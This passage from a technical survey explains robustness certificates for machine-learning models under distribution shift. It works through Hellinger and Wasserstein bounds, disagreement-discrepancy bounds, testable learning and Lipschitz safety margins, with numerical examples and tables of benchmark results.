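$$\epsilon + 2\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)} + \beta(1-2\epsilon).$$

Suppose a system has a 5% error rate under $P$, and 10% of deployment inputs come from a wholly new source. Then $\beta = 0.1$ and the distance is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{0.9}} \approx 0.23$. The three terms are 0.05, 0.131 and 0.09, which gives a certificate of about 27%. But if we know that the shift is exactly this mixture, the error rate can be at most $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 14.5\%$, which occurs when the system fails on every new input.

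The certificate is higher because the ball contains many distributions besides the shift in question. One of them adds no new inputs, but makes each existing error about 5.4 times as likely and each correct input about 0.77 times as likely. Its distance from $P$ is also 0.23, and it raises the error rate from 5% to 27%. The certificate is therefore exact for the ball.

The earlier crosswind, a label shift that raised the share of right-hand positions from a half to four fifths, also has a distance of 0.23. If all the errors were on the right, the error rate there would be 10%, and the wind would raise the overall rate to 8%. A certificate for a given distance covers every type of shift within that distance, so, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge, it is more conservative than necessary when engineers know which type to expect.

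The pessimism is sometimes justified. In the earlier shadow example, the network's error rate rose from 1% to 40%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.41, and the certificate for a 1% error rate at that distance is 40%, exactly the new error rate. The worst shift in the ball is one that singles out the inputs a system gets wrong.

Weber and colleagues also allow for sampling error by replacing the mean and the standard deviation with upper limits that hold simultaneously with a chosen probability. With 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, this raises the 27% to about 30%.

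They computed certificates for large models on several datasets, including the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. As far as they knew, these were the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at that scale. Their calculation for ImageNet needs only the losses on test images, so the size of the network hardly matters. To see how loose the bounds were, they generated 100,000 random changes in class proportions for CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, and Yelp, a set of reviews. Some changes removed classes and others added unseen ones. The actual errors stayed within the bounds by a clear margin, partly because random changes rarely produce the worst case and partly because the ball also includes shifts other than label shifts.

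The fit was much closer in an experiment with coloured handwritten digits. In training, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the classifier had to tell the two groups apart. It learned to use colour, which gave perfect results until the researchers swapped the colours. On mixtures of original and swapped digits in different proportions, the certificates were quite tight. This is because, with no errors under $P$, the first two terms of the formula vanish and the certificate equals $\beta$, the share of swapped digits, which is also the error rate if the classifier gets every swapped digit wrong. This is the most favourable case for the method, since there are no existing errors for a shift to make more common.

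### Wasserstein balls

Hellinger distance takes no account of how similar two inputs are. If every pixel in every picture becomes very slightly brighter, the new pictures may have no exact match among the old ones, and the distance is then 1, its maximum. Weber and colleagues give an example using measurements with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Moving the whole distribution by a vector $v$ gives a Hellinger distance of $\sqrt{1-e^{-\|v\|^2/8}}$. If a picture consisted of 10,000 such measurements and each moved by only 0.05, the length of $v$ would be 5 and the distance about 0.98.

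The Wasserstein distance is better suited to small changes that affect every input. It measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn $P$ into $Q$. Moving one unit of probability from $z_0$ to $z$ adds $c(z,z_0)$ to the total, where $c$ might be the distance between two pictures or its square, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. The ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ contains every distribution that can be reached with a total of at most $\rho$, whether by moving a few inputs a long way or many inputs slightly.

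Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound the worst-case risk by putting a price $\gamma$ on movement. For each original input, they look for the new input with the highest loss after subtracting the price:

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_z \{\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z,z_0)\}.$$

For any $\gamma \ge 0$, the risk anywhere in the ball is then at most

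$$\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(z_0)].$$

The bound follows from the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, which guarantees that $\ell(z) \le \phi_\gamma(z_0) + \gamma\, c(z,z_0)$ when probability moves from $z_0$ to $z$. The average cost of the movement is at most $\rho$, so averaging this inequality over all the movement gives the bound. Sinha and colleagues also show that, for continuous losses and costs, the lowest such bound over all values of $\gamma$ equals the worst-case risk.

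For example, suppose the transport cost is plain distance and the loss is 0–1. The system already fails on 5% of inputs. Another 10% are at distance 1 from the nearest failure, and the remaining 85% are at distance 10 or more. With a budget of 0.05, the most harmful shift moves half of the 10% by a distance of 1, which raises the error rate to 10%. At $\gamma = 1$, the penalised loss is 1 for existing errors and 0 for everything else, so the bound is $1 \times 0.05 + 0.05 = 10\%$. Other values of $\gamma$ give valid but higher bounds, such as 12.5% at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 15% at $\gamma = 2$.

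For a real network, the worst $z$ for each picture is hard to find. A search that takes small steps uphill may stop at a local peak, which gives a value too low to serve as a bound. Sinha and colleagues show that the exact problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,x)$ and have a sharp corner at zero. They instead use smooth units and a large penalty $\gamma$ on squared distance. If the slope of the loss changes slowly enough, subtracting a large enough penalty leaves a function with a single peak, which a simple search can find. But a large $\gamma$ also makes $\gamma\rho$ large unless the radius $\rho$ is small, so they claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

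Distributionally robust training can use the same search. Each step moves a training example to its penalised worst position and adjusts the network on the moved example. This took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the resulting network kept at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test images, and the certificate stayed above the worst loss the researchers found at each radius. However, the plotted certificate did not include the allowance for sampling error, and the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images. Sinha and colleagues warn that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use, because the allowance has to cover every network that training could have produced. Applying the formula to a separate test set makes this allowance much smaller if both the network and $\gamma$ are fixed beforehand.

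There is a simpler bound that needs no search. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the cost is plain distance, moving an input by a distance $d$ raises its loss by at most $Ld$. Averaging over all the movement gives

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + L\rho.$$

Lipschitz constants also give safety margins around individual inputs. The 0–1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps from 0 to 1, so it needs a smoother substitute.

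Both bounds become loose as networks grow, because the exact constants are too hard to compute and engineers combine limits for the separate layers instead. If each of ten layers can stretch a difference by a factor of at most 1.5, multiplying the limits gives about 58. The whole network might always stretch differences by far less, since the difference one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. The smoothness limit that Sinha and colleagues need has the same problem. Weber and colleagues compared both Wasserstein certificates with their own Hellinger certificate on small networks of increasing width and depth. The Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks grew, and the smoothness-based one quickly became vacuous as the shift increased, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. The data had only two dimensions and the shift was a known displacement,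 so both distances could be calculated exactly.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the straight line $L\rho$ with a curve. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest increase in loss from moving any one sample input by at most a distance $t$. The curve is the lowest one that lies on or above $\Delta$ and is concave, so it never gets steeper as $t$ increases. When the cost is plain distance, the height of this curve at $\rho$ bounds the increase in risk. Concavity matters because a shift can move different inputs by different distances, and the average height of a concave curve over those distances is never more than its height at the average distance.

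Chu's curve gives a much tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant when a loss levels off. For example, half the squared error, capped at 0.5, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the estimate can change by 3, the Lipschitz bound on the increase in loss is 3, even though the loss can never exceed 0.5. Chu's curve gives 0.5. If the estimate can change by 0.5, the Lipschitz bound is 0.5 and Chu's curve gives 0.375.

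Calculating the curve for a whole network is usually intractable, so Chu bounds each layer with its own concave curve and combines them. This improves on the Lipschitz limit for layers whose output levels off, including sigmoid and tanh units, normalisation, and attention with bounded inputs. It doesn't improve the limit for linear layers or ReLU units, or therefore for a plain ReLU network with an ordinary Lipschitz loss. Another weakness is that the exact curve depends on the most sensitive input in the sample. In the example with a budget of 0.05, Chu's bound is also 10%. If one correctly classified input were at distance 0.01 from a failure, the curve would reach 1 at that distance and the bound would be vacuous, although the true worst-case risk would barely change.

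Chu tested the layer-by-layer version on a network that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid from two map coordinates. The network has two layers of 16 tanh units. At radii up to 0.001, the new bound was consistently tighter than the Lipschitz bound. This supports the theory for small networks with saturating units, but provides little evidence about large image classifiers.

### The choice of radius

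All these certificates assume that the true $Q$ lies inside the set, and the mathematics does not determine how large the set should be. In the shadow example, an engineer who chose $\alpha = 20\%$ would have obtained a worst-case risk of 5%. The actual risk after the shift was 40%, which exceeded this bound because pictures with shadows became 40 times as likely and the set allowed only a factor of 5. Covering that shift would have required an $\alpha$ of 2.5% or less.

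Of the three parameters, $\alpha$ is the easiest to connect to a practical requirement. Li and colleagues suggest setting it to the size of the smallest group that must receive good service. In the warfarin data, if the aim is to protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, the smallest such group makes up 5% of the patients. Li and colleagues criticise sets based on distances between distributions as "often contrived and difficult to interpret". The criticism is fair if the reader is told only that $\rho = 0.23$, though it helps to know that this radius allows up to 10% wholly new inputs. But if new inputs are the only concern, the ball is unnecessary, and the direct calculation gives 14.5% instead of 27%.

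The distance is hard to measure even with data from deployment, and Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance from data largely an open problem. Two collections of photographs usually have no exact picture in common, so the distance between the collections is 1 even if both come from the same camera on the same day. Sorting the pictures into categories, such as with and without shadows, makes a calculation possible. However, merging inputs into categories can only reduce the distance, so the result may be too small and lead to a bound that understates the worst-case loss. The HΔH divergence avoids the need for exact matches by comparing only what a class of classifiers can detect. Concept shift can also go undetected if the pictures are unlabelled. After the camera is remounted, the measured distance between the inputs could be 0 while the distance between the joint distributions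 of inputs and answers is large. Weber and colleagues could calculate the distances exactly in their experiments with class proportions and coloured digits because they created the shifts themselves.

For Wasserstein balls, even the case without any shift is difficult. Certificates often use a ball around the training sample, and the ball must be large enough to contain $P$ itself. With $N$ examples of $n$ dimensions each, the necessary radius shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-1/n}$ when $n$ is large. Chu gives a value of about 0.998 for a billion examples with 12,288 dimensions, so the radius is about 0.2% smaller than with a single example, ignoring constant factors.

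The cost function may also fail to reflect which changes matter for the task. In a runway picture of 8 × 16 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, the centreline might be one column of eight pixels that is 0.5 brighter than the tarmac. Moving the line one column to the side changes 16 pixels by 0.5 each, a Euclidean distance of 2. Making the whole picture brighter by 0.2 changes all 128 pixels, a distance of about 2.3. Only moving the line changes the plane's true offset, even though it is the smaller change by this measure. A radius big enough for ordinary changes in daylight therefore also includes pictures in which the line is somewhere else.

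Another problem is that, beyond some radius, the certificate counts reasonable answers as errors if the cost function forbids changes to the right answer, as it did in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. The picture with the moved line is still labeled with its old offset, so a network is penalized for estimating the new one correctly. Similarly, when Sinha and colleagues altered an 8 until their robust network classified it as a 3, they found the mistake reasonable to the human eye.

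One defence is that nobody has to choose a single radius. An engineer can plot the bound against the radius and see how large a shift the system tolerates before the loss becomes unacceptable. For the Hellinger certificate and a system with a 5% error rate, some points on the curve are:

| Share of wholly new inputs | Distance | Certificate | Worst error for that exact mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
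| 1% | 0.07 | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 27% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 72% | 52.5% |

Li and colleagues do the same for subpopulations by setting a maximum acceptable loss and finding the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst-case risk stays below it. In the example with five parts of the day, a limit of 10% gives an $\alpha$ of about 37%, so the system is acceptable for any mix of those parts that makes up at least 37% of the original population.

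These curves can also help an engineer choose between models. Suppose a second taxiing network has an error rate of 6% in every part of the day. It does worse on the ordinary test than the first network, which has an error rate of 5%. But the first network's worst-case risk rises to 15% at $\alpha = 20\%$, while the second network's stays at 6%. The curves cross at $\alpha = 75\%$, and the second network has the lower worst-case risk for every smaller value. The engineer then only has to decide whether shifts with $\alpha$ below 75% are plausible.

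Comparing models by these curves sometimes adds nothing to their test results. With the 0–1 loss, the Hellinger certificate depends on the model only through its error rate under $P$, and so does the subpopulation bound if any collection of inputs counts as a group. The model with the lower test error then has the lower curve at every radius until both reach 1. The curves become informative when the loss can vary in size, when the engineer chooses meaningful attributes, or when the bound depends on how the network responds to small changes. For instance, a system whose loss is always 0.05 has the same average loss as one with a 5% error rate and a 0–1 loss. But its Hellinger certificate at a distance of 0.23 is 14.5% instead of 27%, because no reweighting of familiar inputs can raise its loss. Even when the curves rank models usefully, they don't bound the loss in deployment until someone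 commits to a radius.

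## Bounds from unlabelled deployment data

An airline that starts flying after dark can record 10,000 night pictures in a few evenings. Measuring the plane's true offset in each one takes much longer, so the pictures are unlabelled at first. Even without labels, the engineer can see how dark the pictures are, which of them resemble training pictures and how the network responds to them, and so no longer has to choose a radius and guard against every distribution inside it. But the two-worlds argument still applies to the missing labels, so any bound needs an assumption about them. The bound also covers only the conditions of those evenings, so the engineer needs new pictures if fog arrives a month later.

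### The disagreement bound

Rosenfeld and Garg base their bound on a second model, the critic, which is trained to agree with the classifier on inputs from $P$ and disagree with it on inputs from $Q$. The critic's labels roughly fit the data from $P$, and if they were correct, the classifier would be wrong on as many inputs from $Q$ as training could find.

For a classifier $f$ and a critic $g$, the disagreement discrepancy is

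$$\Delta(f,g) = \Pr_Q[f(x)\neq g(x)] - \Pr_P[f(x)\neq g(x)].$$

Now put the true labelling $y^*$ in place of the critic. Disagreeing with the right answer is the same as making an error, so $\Delta(f,y^*)$ is the difference between the two error rates, and

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta(f,y^*).$$

This equation holds for any classifier, provided that each input has one right answer, the same in training and in deployment. Computing its last term requires deployment labels. The assumption is that $\Delta(f,y^*) \le \Delta(f,g)$, meaning the gap measured against the true labels is no larger than the gap measured against the critic. Then $R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \Delta(f,g)$, and an engineer can estimate both terms on the right without deployment labels.

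The estimates need an allowance for sampling error. With $n_P$ labelled examples and $n_Q$ unlabelled deployment inputs, all held back from the critic's training, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ in the form

$$R_Q(f) \le \hat{R}_P(f) + \hat{\Delta}(f,g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P + 4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}},$$

where the hats mark values measured on the samples. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its expected value. The 4 appears because a labelled example can move the estimate in either direction. It raises the estimate if the classifier and the critic share a wrong answer, and lowers it if the classifier is right and the critic disagrees. A deployment input can only raise it or leave it alone, so its range is half as wide, and the inequality squares the ranges.

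Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of 10,000 held-out morning pictures. The critic disagrees with it on 3% of those pictures and on 15% of 10,000 night pictures, a gap of 12 points. At 99% confidence the sampling term is 3.4 points, so the bound is $5 + 12 + 3.4 = 20.4\%$. Labels would help far more here than extra unlabelled pictures. If the classifier were wrong on 10% of a labelled night sample, about 220 pictures would be enough for the simple test-set formula to give a bound below 20.4%.

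The critic is a linear function of numbers the classifier has already computed, either its features (the values in its last internal layer) or its logits (the final scores for each class). If the critic could be any function, it would memorise the morning answers and reverse every night answer, which would give a gap of 1 and a vacuous bound. Restricting the critic also means that the assumption can fail, as in the wet-runway example.

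This bound concerns only the classifier in use. The Ben-David bound relies on the HΔH divergence, which takes the worst pair of classifiers in a whole class, including pairs that are badly wrong on the training data. Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the difference with circles and squares on a plane, where a straight line separates all the training points from all the deployment points. The divergence is then at its maximum, so the Ben-David bound is vacuous. But in their drawing, a straight line that still classifies the training points correctly can disagree with the classifier on only about half of the deployment points, so the new bound is about 0.5. If such a line could disagree on all of them, the new bound would be 1, which would be correct because a simple labelling would then make every answer wrong.

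### Results on image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks at $\delta = 0.01$. The shifts included satellite pictures from later years, tissue slides from other hospitals, drawings in place of photographs, and artificial frost and blur. They compared the bound with four methods that estimate the deployment error from the network's confidence scores. Average thresholded confidence, for example, sets a threshold so that the share of training-like inputs scoring below it equals the known error rate on those inputs. If the threshold is 0.6 and 14% of deployment inputs score below it, the estimated error is 14%.

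The validity rate in this table is the share of shifts on which the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The last column covers networks from domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network to represent training and deployment inputs similarly.

| Method | Validity rate | Mean absolute error | Validity rate, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 0.106 | 1.7% |
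| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 0.105 | 1.7% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 0.069 | 18.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 0.067 | 18.3% |
| Disagreement bound from logits | 98.9% | 0.150 | 75.0% |
| The same without the sampling term | 75.6% | 0.083 | 41.7% |
| Disagreement bound from features | 100% | 0.281 | 100% |

The competing methods are designed to estimate the error accurately, so an unbiased one would be too low about half the time. These methods were too low on 70% to 88% of shifts, and the shortfall grew as the true error rose. The bound from logits was typically about 15 points above the true error, and its failure rate of 1.1% was close to the 1% that $\delta$ allows.

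One objection is that adding a margin can make any estimate safer. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this with each competing method, learning the margin on all but one of the datasets and applying it to the one left out. With a margin aimed at 95% validity, average thresholded confidence reached 94.4% validity with the same mean absolute error as the disagreement bound, a much closer result than the table suggests. The remaining difference is in the failures, where adjusted average thresholded confidence understated the error by almost 9 points on average, compared with about 0.1 for the disagreement bound.

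The bound's validity also depends considerably on its sampling term, dropping to 75.6% without it. Some test sets were tiny, and with 68 deployment pictures the term alone adds at least 18 points, which could hide a false assumption. With enough data and labels, one can check the assumption afterwards, because it is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling error. Rosenfeld and Garg did this for the shifts with at least 500 deployment pictures, leaving out the domain-adversarial networks. With a one-in-a-million chance of error, they confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of these shifts when the critic used features and 25.7% when it used logits. The other shifts do not refute the assumption, but for most of them the only evidence for the tighter version is that the bound held.

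The critic's training gives a rough warning, without any labels, that a bound may fail. A critic with enough features quickly learns to agree with the classifier on the training data. As Rosenfeld and Garg removed features, this learning slowed at about the point where the bounds started to fail. They turned this into a score that correlates roughly with how tight the bound is, although they call it far from perfect.

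The fall to 75% for domain-adversarial networks was predictable from the method. Such training adjusts the features until a second network, the discriminator, can no longer tell training inputs from deployment inputs. But any critic with a large gap would make a good discriminator. Label an input "deployment" when the critic and the classifier disagree, and "training" when they agree. If the two sources are equally common, this rule is right with probability

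$$\frac{1+\Delta(f,g)}{2}.$$

If training has reduced every simple discriminator to 55% accuracy, no simple critic can have a gap above 10 points, however many errors the network makes. Training that removes the differences a critic needs may therefore lower the bound without reducing the errors. When the bound failed on these networks, it understated the error by about 5 points on average. The version that uses features never failed, presumably because its critic had more information. A low gap is weaker evidence of a low error rate if the network was trained to have a low bound, or was chosen from many networks for having one.

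### A flaw in the critic's training

Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic with a gradient-based method, which needs a smooth objective. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so they use a substitute. For each deployment input, it penalises the critic's score for the classifier's answer according to how that score compares with the average score of the other answers. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with more than two classes, even perfect optimisation of this substitute can fail to find the critic with the largest gap.

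For example, suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of picture makes up 7% of training inputs and 10% of deployment inputs. A critic that disagrees with the classifier on all of these pictures adds 3 percentage points to the gap. But in the form that Marchant and colleagues analyse, the best solution to the smooth problem gives the classifier's answer a probability of 14% and each of the other nine 9.5%. The classifier's answer is still the most likely, so the critic agrees with it and the 3 points are lost. Missing this gap lowers the bound, so the bound can look tighter when it is invalid.

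Their replacement is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the critic gives the classifier's answer. Marchant and colleagues claim to prove that optimising it finds the largest gap, given unlimited data and a critic of unlimited capacity. The proof seems to contain an error. The replacement depends only on $p$, which is 41% in the example. The critic disagrees with the classifier, as it should, if one other answer has the remaining 59%, but it still agrees if the nine others share that equally, at 6.5% each. The case for the replacement therefore rests on the experiments.

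In those experiments, on the same 11 benchmarks, the new objective gave a larger gap than the old one in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For the domain-adversarial networks, the bound failed 13 times with the old objective and 6 times with the new one.

However, both versions failed more often than they should have when Marchant and colleagues set $\delta$ low. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they left domain-adversarial networks out of that count, and Marchant and colleagues may have included them. In any case, $\delta$ covers only bad luck in sampling. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 in the example with 10,000 pictures adds less than a point to the bound, which is too little if the gap under the true labels is 5 points larger than the critic's.

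Marchant and colleagues also ran a stress test in which an attacker changes some of the deployment pictures. The attacker knows the right answers and may alter each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. The attack repeats two steps 20 times:

1. Adjust the chosen pictures so that the classifier gets them wrong and the critic agrees with the classifier.
2. Train the critic further on the altered pictures, as an engineer who received them would.

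On a newer CIFAR-10 test set, attacking half of the pictures raised the true error from 9% to 36%. The new objective's bound stayed at about 29%, and the old one's at about 20%. Marchant and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from any single pair of datasets, because they ran each attack only once. But across all the pairs, the bounds understated the error more often as the share of attacked pictures rose. The new objective produced the fewest failures at every level, partly because its bound was often 1, which gives no information. Even without an attack, this happened on 7 of the 17 pairs, compared with 3 for the old objective.

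A critic can also be used to detect harmful shifts. Following a method from 2023, Marchant and colleagues trained critics on small groups of heart patients and flagged a harmful shift when the disagreement was unusually high. With 10 patients, the probability that a shifted group scored higher than an unshifted one was 0.82 with the earlier method's objective and 0.91 with theirs. With 50 patients, both were above 0.99. However, failing to detect a shift does not bound the error.

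### Rejecting the deployment sample

Klivans and colleagues attach a guarantee to the absence of an alarm. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It then either rejects the deployment sample as a whole (declining to answer individual inputs is a separate technique) or returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions:

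- Soundness: the probability that it returns a classifier with an error rate above $\epsilon$ under $Q$ is at most $\delta$. This version applies if some function in the chosen class labels both $P$ and $Q$ perfectly. Otherwise the limit on the error is a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$, the algorithm returns a classifier with probability at least $1-\delta$.

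Without completeness, an algorithm could reject everything, which, like a bound of $M$, would be sound but useless. Soundness must hold for every distribution of deployment inputs, so the engineer need not assume that the shift is small.

One way to meet the conditions is to work out which inputs the training data leave in doubt. Suppose inputs are points on a plane, training inputs follow a round bell-shaped distribution centred on the origin, and the true boundary is a straight line through the origin. The training data fix the direction of this line to within one degree on either side. The answers remain uncertain only in two opposite wedges, each two degrees wide, which contain about 1.1% of training inputs. The algorithm counts the deployment inputs in the wedges. If 2% of deployment inputs are in the wedges, the error rate is at most about 2%, wherever the other 98% lie. If 30% are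 in the wedges, the algorithm rejects the sample. The algorithm assumes that one straight line gives the right answers everywhere, which rules out World B from the two-worlds argument.

This method needs exponentially many samples for boundaries that can lie anywhere. A more general method by Klivans and colleagues compares moments. A moment is the average of a product of input coordinates, such as $x_1^2x_2$, and its degree is the number of factors.

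1. Estimate the moments of the deployment inputs up to some degree, and reject if any of them differs much from its value under $P$.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial to the training labels and return its sign as the classifier.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. In one dimension, the squared difference between $x$ and $x^2$ is $x^2 - 2x^3 + x^4$. For a standard normal distribution, the second, third and fourth moments are 1, 0 and 3, so the average is 4. A distribution with probability 2/3 at 0 and 1/6 at each of $\pm\sqrt{3}$ has the same three moments and therefore the same average. If two polynomials enclose the true labelling from above and below at every point, and are close together on average under $P$, they are also close on average under $Q$ when the moments match. Matching a limited set of moments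 is the sort of weaker contract that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for.

The first algorithms of this kind covered only classification, and mostly simple classes of functions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms for neural networks that estimate a number. Loss here is the root mean squared error, and the algorithms guarantee that the loss under $Q$ is at most the best loss any network in the class achieves under $P$, plus $\lambda + \epsilon$. The table gives running times for some of the classes in the two papers, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates.

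| Functions | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary through the origin | Log-concave (including bell-shaped) | polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| Any straight boundary, with perfect labels | Gaussian | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Region enclosed by $k$ straight boundaries | Gaussian or random bits | $d^{\tilde{O}(k^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision tree with $s$ nodes | Random bits | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |
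| Sigmoid network, one hidden layer | Bounded | polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| Single ReLU unit | Bounded | polynomial in $d$, times $2^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Network of depth $t$ with Lipschitz units, $k$ in its first layer | Bounded | polynomial in $d$, times $2^{\tilde{O}(k^{1.5}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon)}$ |

Klivans and colleagues prove that, in the general form of the problem, any algorithm needs time that grows like $2^d$ in the number of coordinates $d$ to learn convex regions or functions that can only rise when an input rises. Without a shift, learning these classes takes roughly $2^{\sqrt{d}}$. For 100 coordinates, ignoring constants, that is about $10^{30}$ steps with a shift and a thousand without.

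These results are far from applying to the deep networks in use. Even a runway picture of 8 × 16 pixels has about 12 million moments of degree 4. Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid listing them by working with similarities between pairs of examples, but deeper networks still require a very large amount of computation. For a network of depth 3 with 100 units in its first layer and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exponent in the last row is 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The results for bounded inputs also require limits on how much of the variation in the training data comes from rare extremes and on the size of the true answers in deployment. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that some limit on the true answers is unavoidable, because a few enormous values that could not be predicted from the training data could make the squared loss arbitrarily large.

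The algorithms also return their own function, essentially a fitted polynomial, so they cannot certify a network that an engineer has already trained. The disagreement bound can certify such a network, but its justification is weaker. The algorithms' guarantee still contains $\lambda$, which cannot be measured. Completeness requires acceptance only when the inputs have not shifted, so an algorithm could reject the airline's night pictures every time and still meet both conditions.

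## Safety margins around inputs and outputs

Engineers in older fields rarely know exactly what load a structure will carry, so they build it to carry more than its rating. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines a safety factor as the ratio of the largest load a system can carry without failing to the load it was designed to carry. The safety margin is the difference between the two. A beam rated for 10 tonnes that can hold 30 has a safety factor of 3 and a safety margin of 20 tonnes. The owner does not need to know what the beam will carry, as long as the total is less than 30 tonnes.

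### What a safety factor needs

The factor of 3 is useful for beams because the load is a single number that anyone can measure, engineers know how steel fails and at what stress, and an overloaded beam usually bends before it breaks. An ordinary neural network has none of these properties.

The 8 × 16 runway picture has 128 brightness values that can change independently, rather than a single load, and a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Engineers often reduce all the changes to one number, the Euclidean distance between the old picture and the new one, but this distance poorly predicts which changes cause trouble, as the earlier example of the moved centreline showed.

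For a classifier, the nearest equivalent of a breaking point is the decision boundary, where the answer changes from one class to another. Varshney points out that the training data determine this boundary's position only where examples are plentiful. Elsewhere, its position depends on the learning method's built-in biases, and he calls an input's distance from it "fairly meaningless". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker can usually make an image classifier fail with a change too small for people to see.

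Varshney's own translation of the safety factor into machine learning uses risk in place of load. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever is unknown about deployment, $R(h,\theta)$ for the risk of model $h$ under $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the risk of the best model for someone who knew $\theta$. The engineer then chooses $h$ to minimise either the largest ratio or the largest difference:

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\theta\,[R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)].$$

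The choice matters, as these invented error rates for two taxiing networks show:

| | Day | Night | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible model | 1% | 10% | | |
| Network A | 2% | 12% | 2 | 2 points |
| Network B | 1.5% | 14% | 1.5 | 4 points |

B has the smaller ratio, but A has the smaller difference. Both numbers measure how far a network falls short of the best possible one, so they should be small, whereas a beam's reserve should be large. A network with a ratio of 1 could still be wrong on a tenth of night pictures. Like $\lambda$ in the Ben-David bound, $R^*(\theta)$ depends on the right answers in deployment. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses "safety margin" for another quantity that should be small, the difference between a model's performance on its training set and in the open world.

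Some other safety margins are closer to a beam's reserve strength. Engineers can train a network on a wider range of conditions than it will operate in, calculate how far an input can move before the network's answer changes, or widen the output range to allow for error.

### Margins from Lipschitz constants

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and answers with the highest. Suppose the top two scores for a picture differ by 1.5, and this gap has a Lipschitz constant of 3. Moving the picture by a distance $d$ can then reduce the gap by at most $3d$. The runner-up cannot overtake until the picture has moved by 0.5, so this is the certified radius if there are only two classes. With more classes, the engineer repeats the calculation for every rival $j$ of the top class $A$ and takes the smallest result:

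$$r(x) = \min_{j\neq A} \frac{s_A(x)-s_j(x)}{L_j},$$

where $s$ is a score and $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between $A$ and $j$. The runner-up does not always determine the radius. If a third class is 3 points behind but its gap has a Lipschitz constant of 10, the radius falls to 0.3. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, puts the time for this check at milliseconds per input, although rounding errors can make a certificate false.

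The certified radius is only as accurate as the Lipschitz constants used to compute it. Computing them exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, and the usual substitute, the product of the layers' constants, can be far too high. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return the original input, so the true constant is 1. Using 4 instead of 1 makes the certified radius a quarter of what it could be.

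Even an exact Lipschitz constant can give a certified radius that is too small, because the constant must cover the steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs no camera would produce. If the gap between the network's top two scores changes only a tenth as fast around a particular picture, the certified radius there is about a tenth of the true one. The certificate is still sound, but it covers fewer changes than the network can withstand.

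One remedy is to design the network so that the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is accurate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers built from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve the distance between any two inputs. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product is 1 at any depth. Attention, the operation that lets most large models combine information from different parts of an input, has no simple Lipschitz limit, so LipNeXt instead shifts some of the features by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that, among single-channel filters that wrap around at the edges, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all distances.

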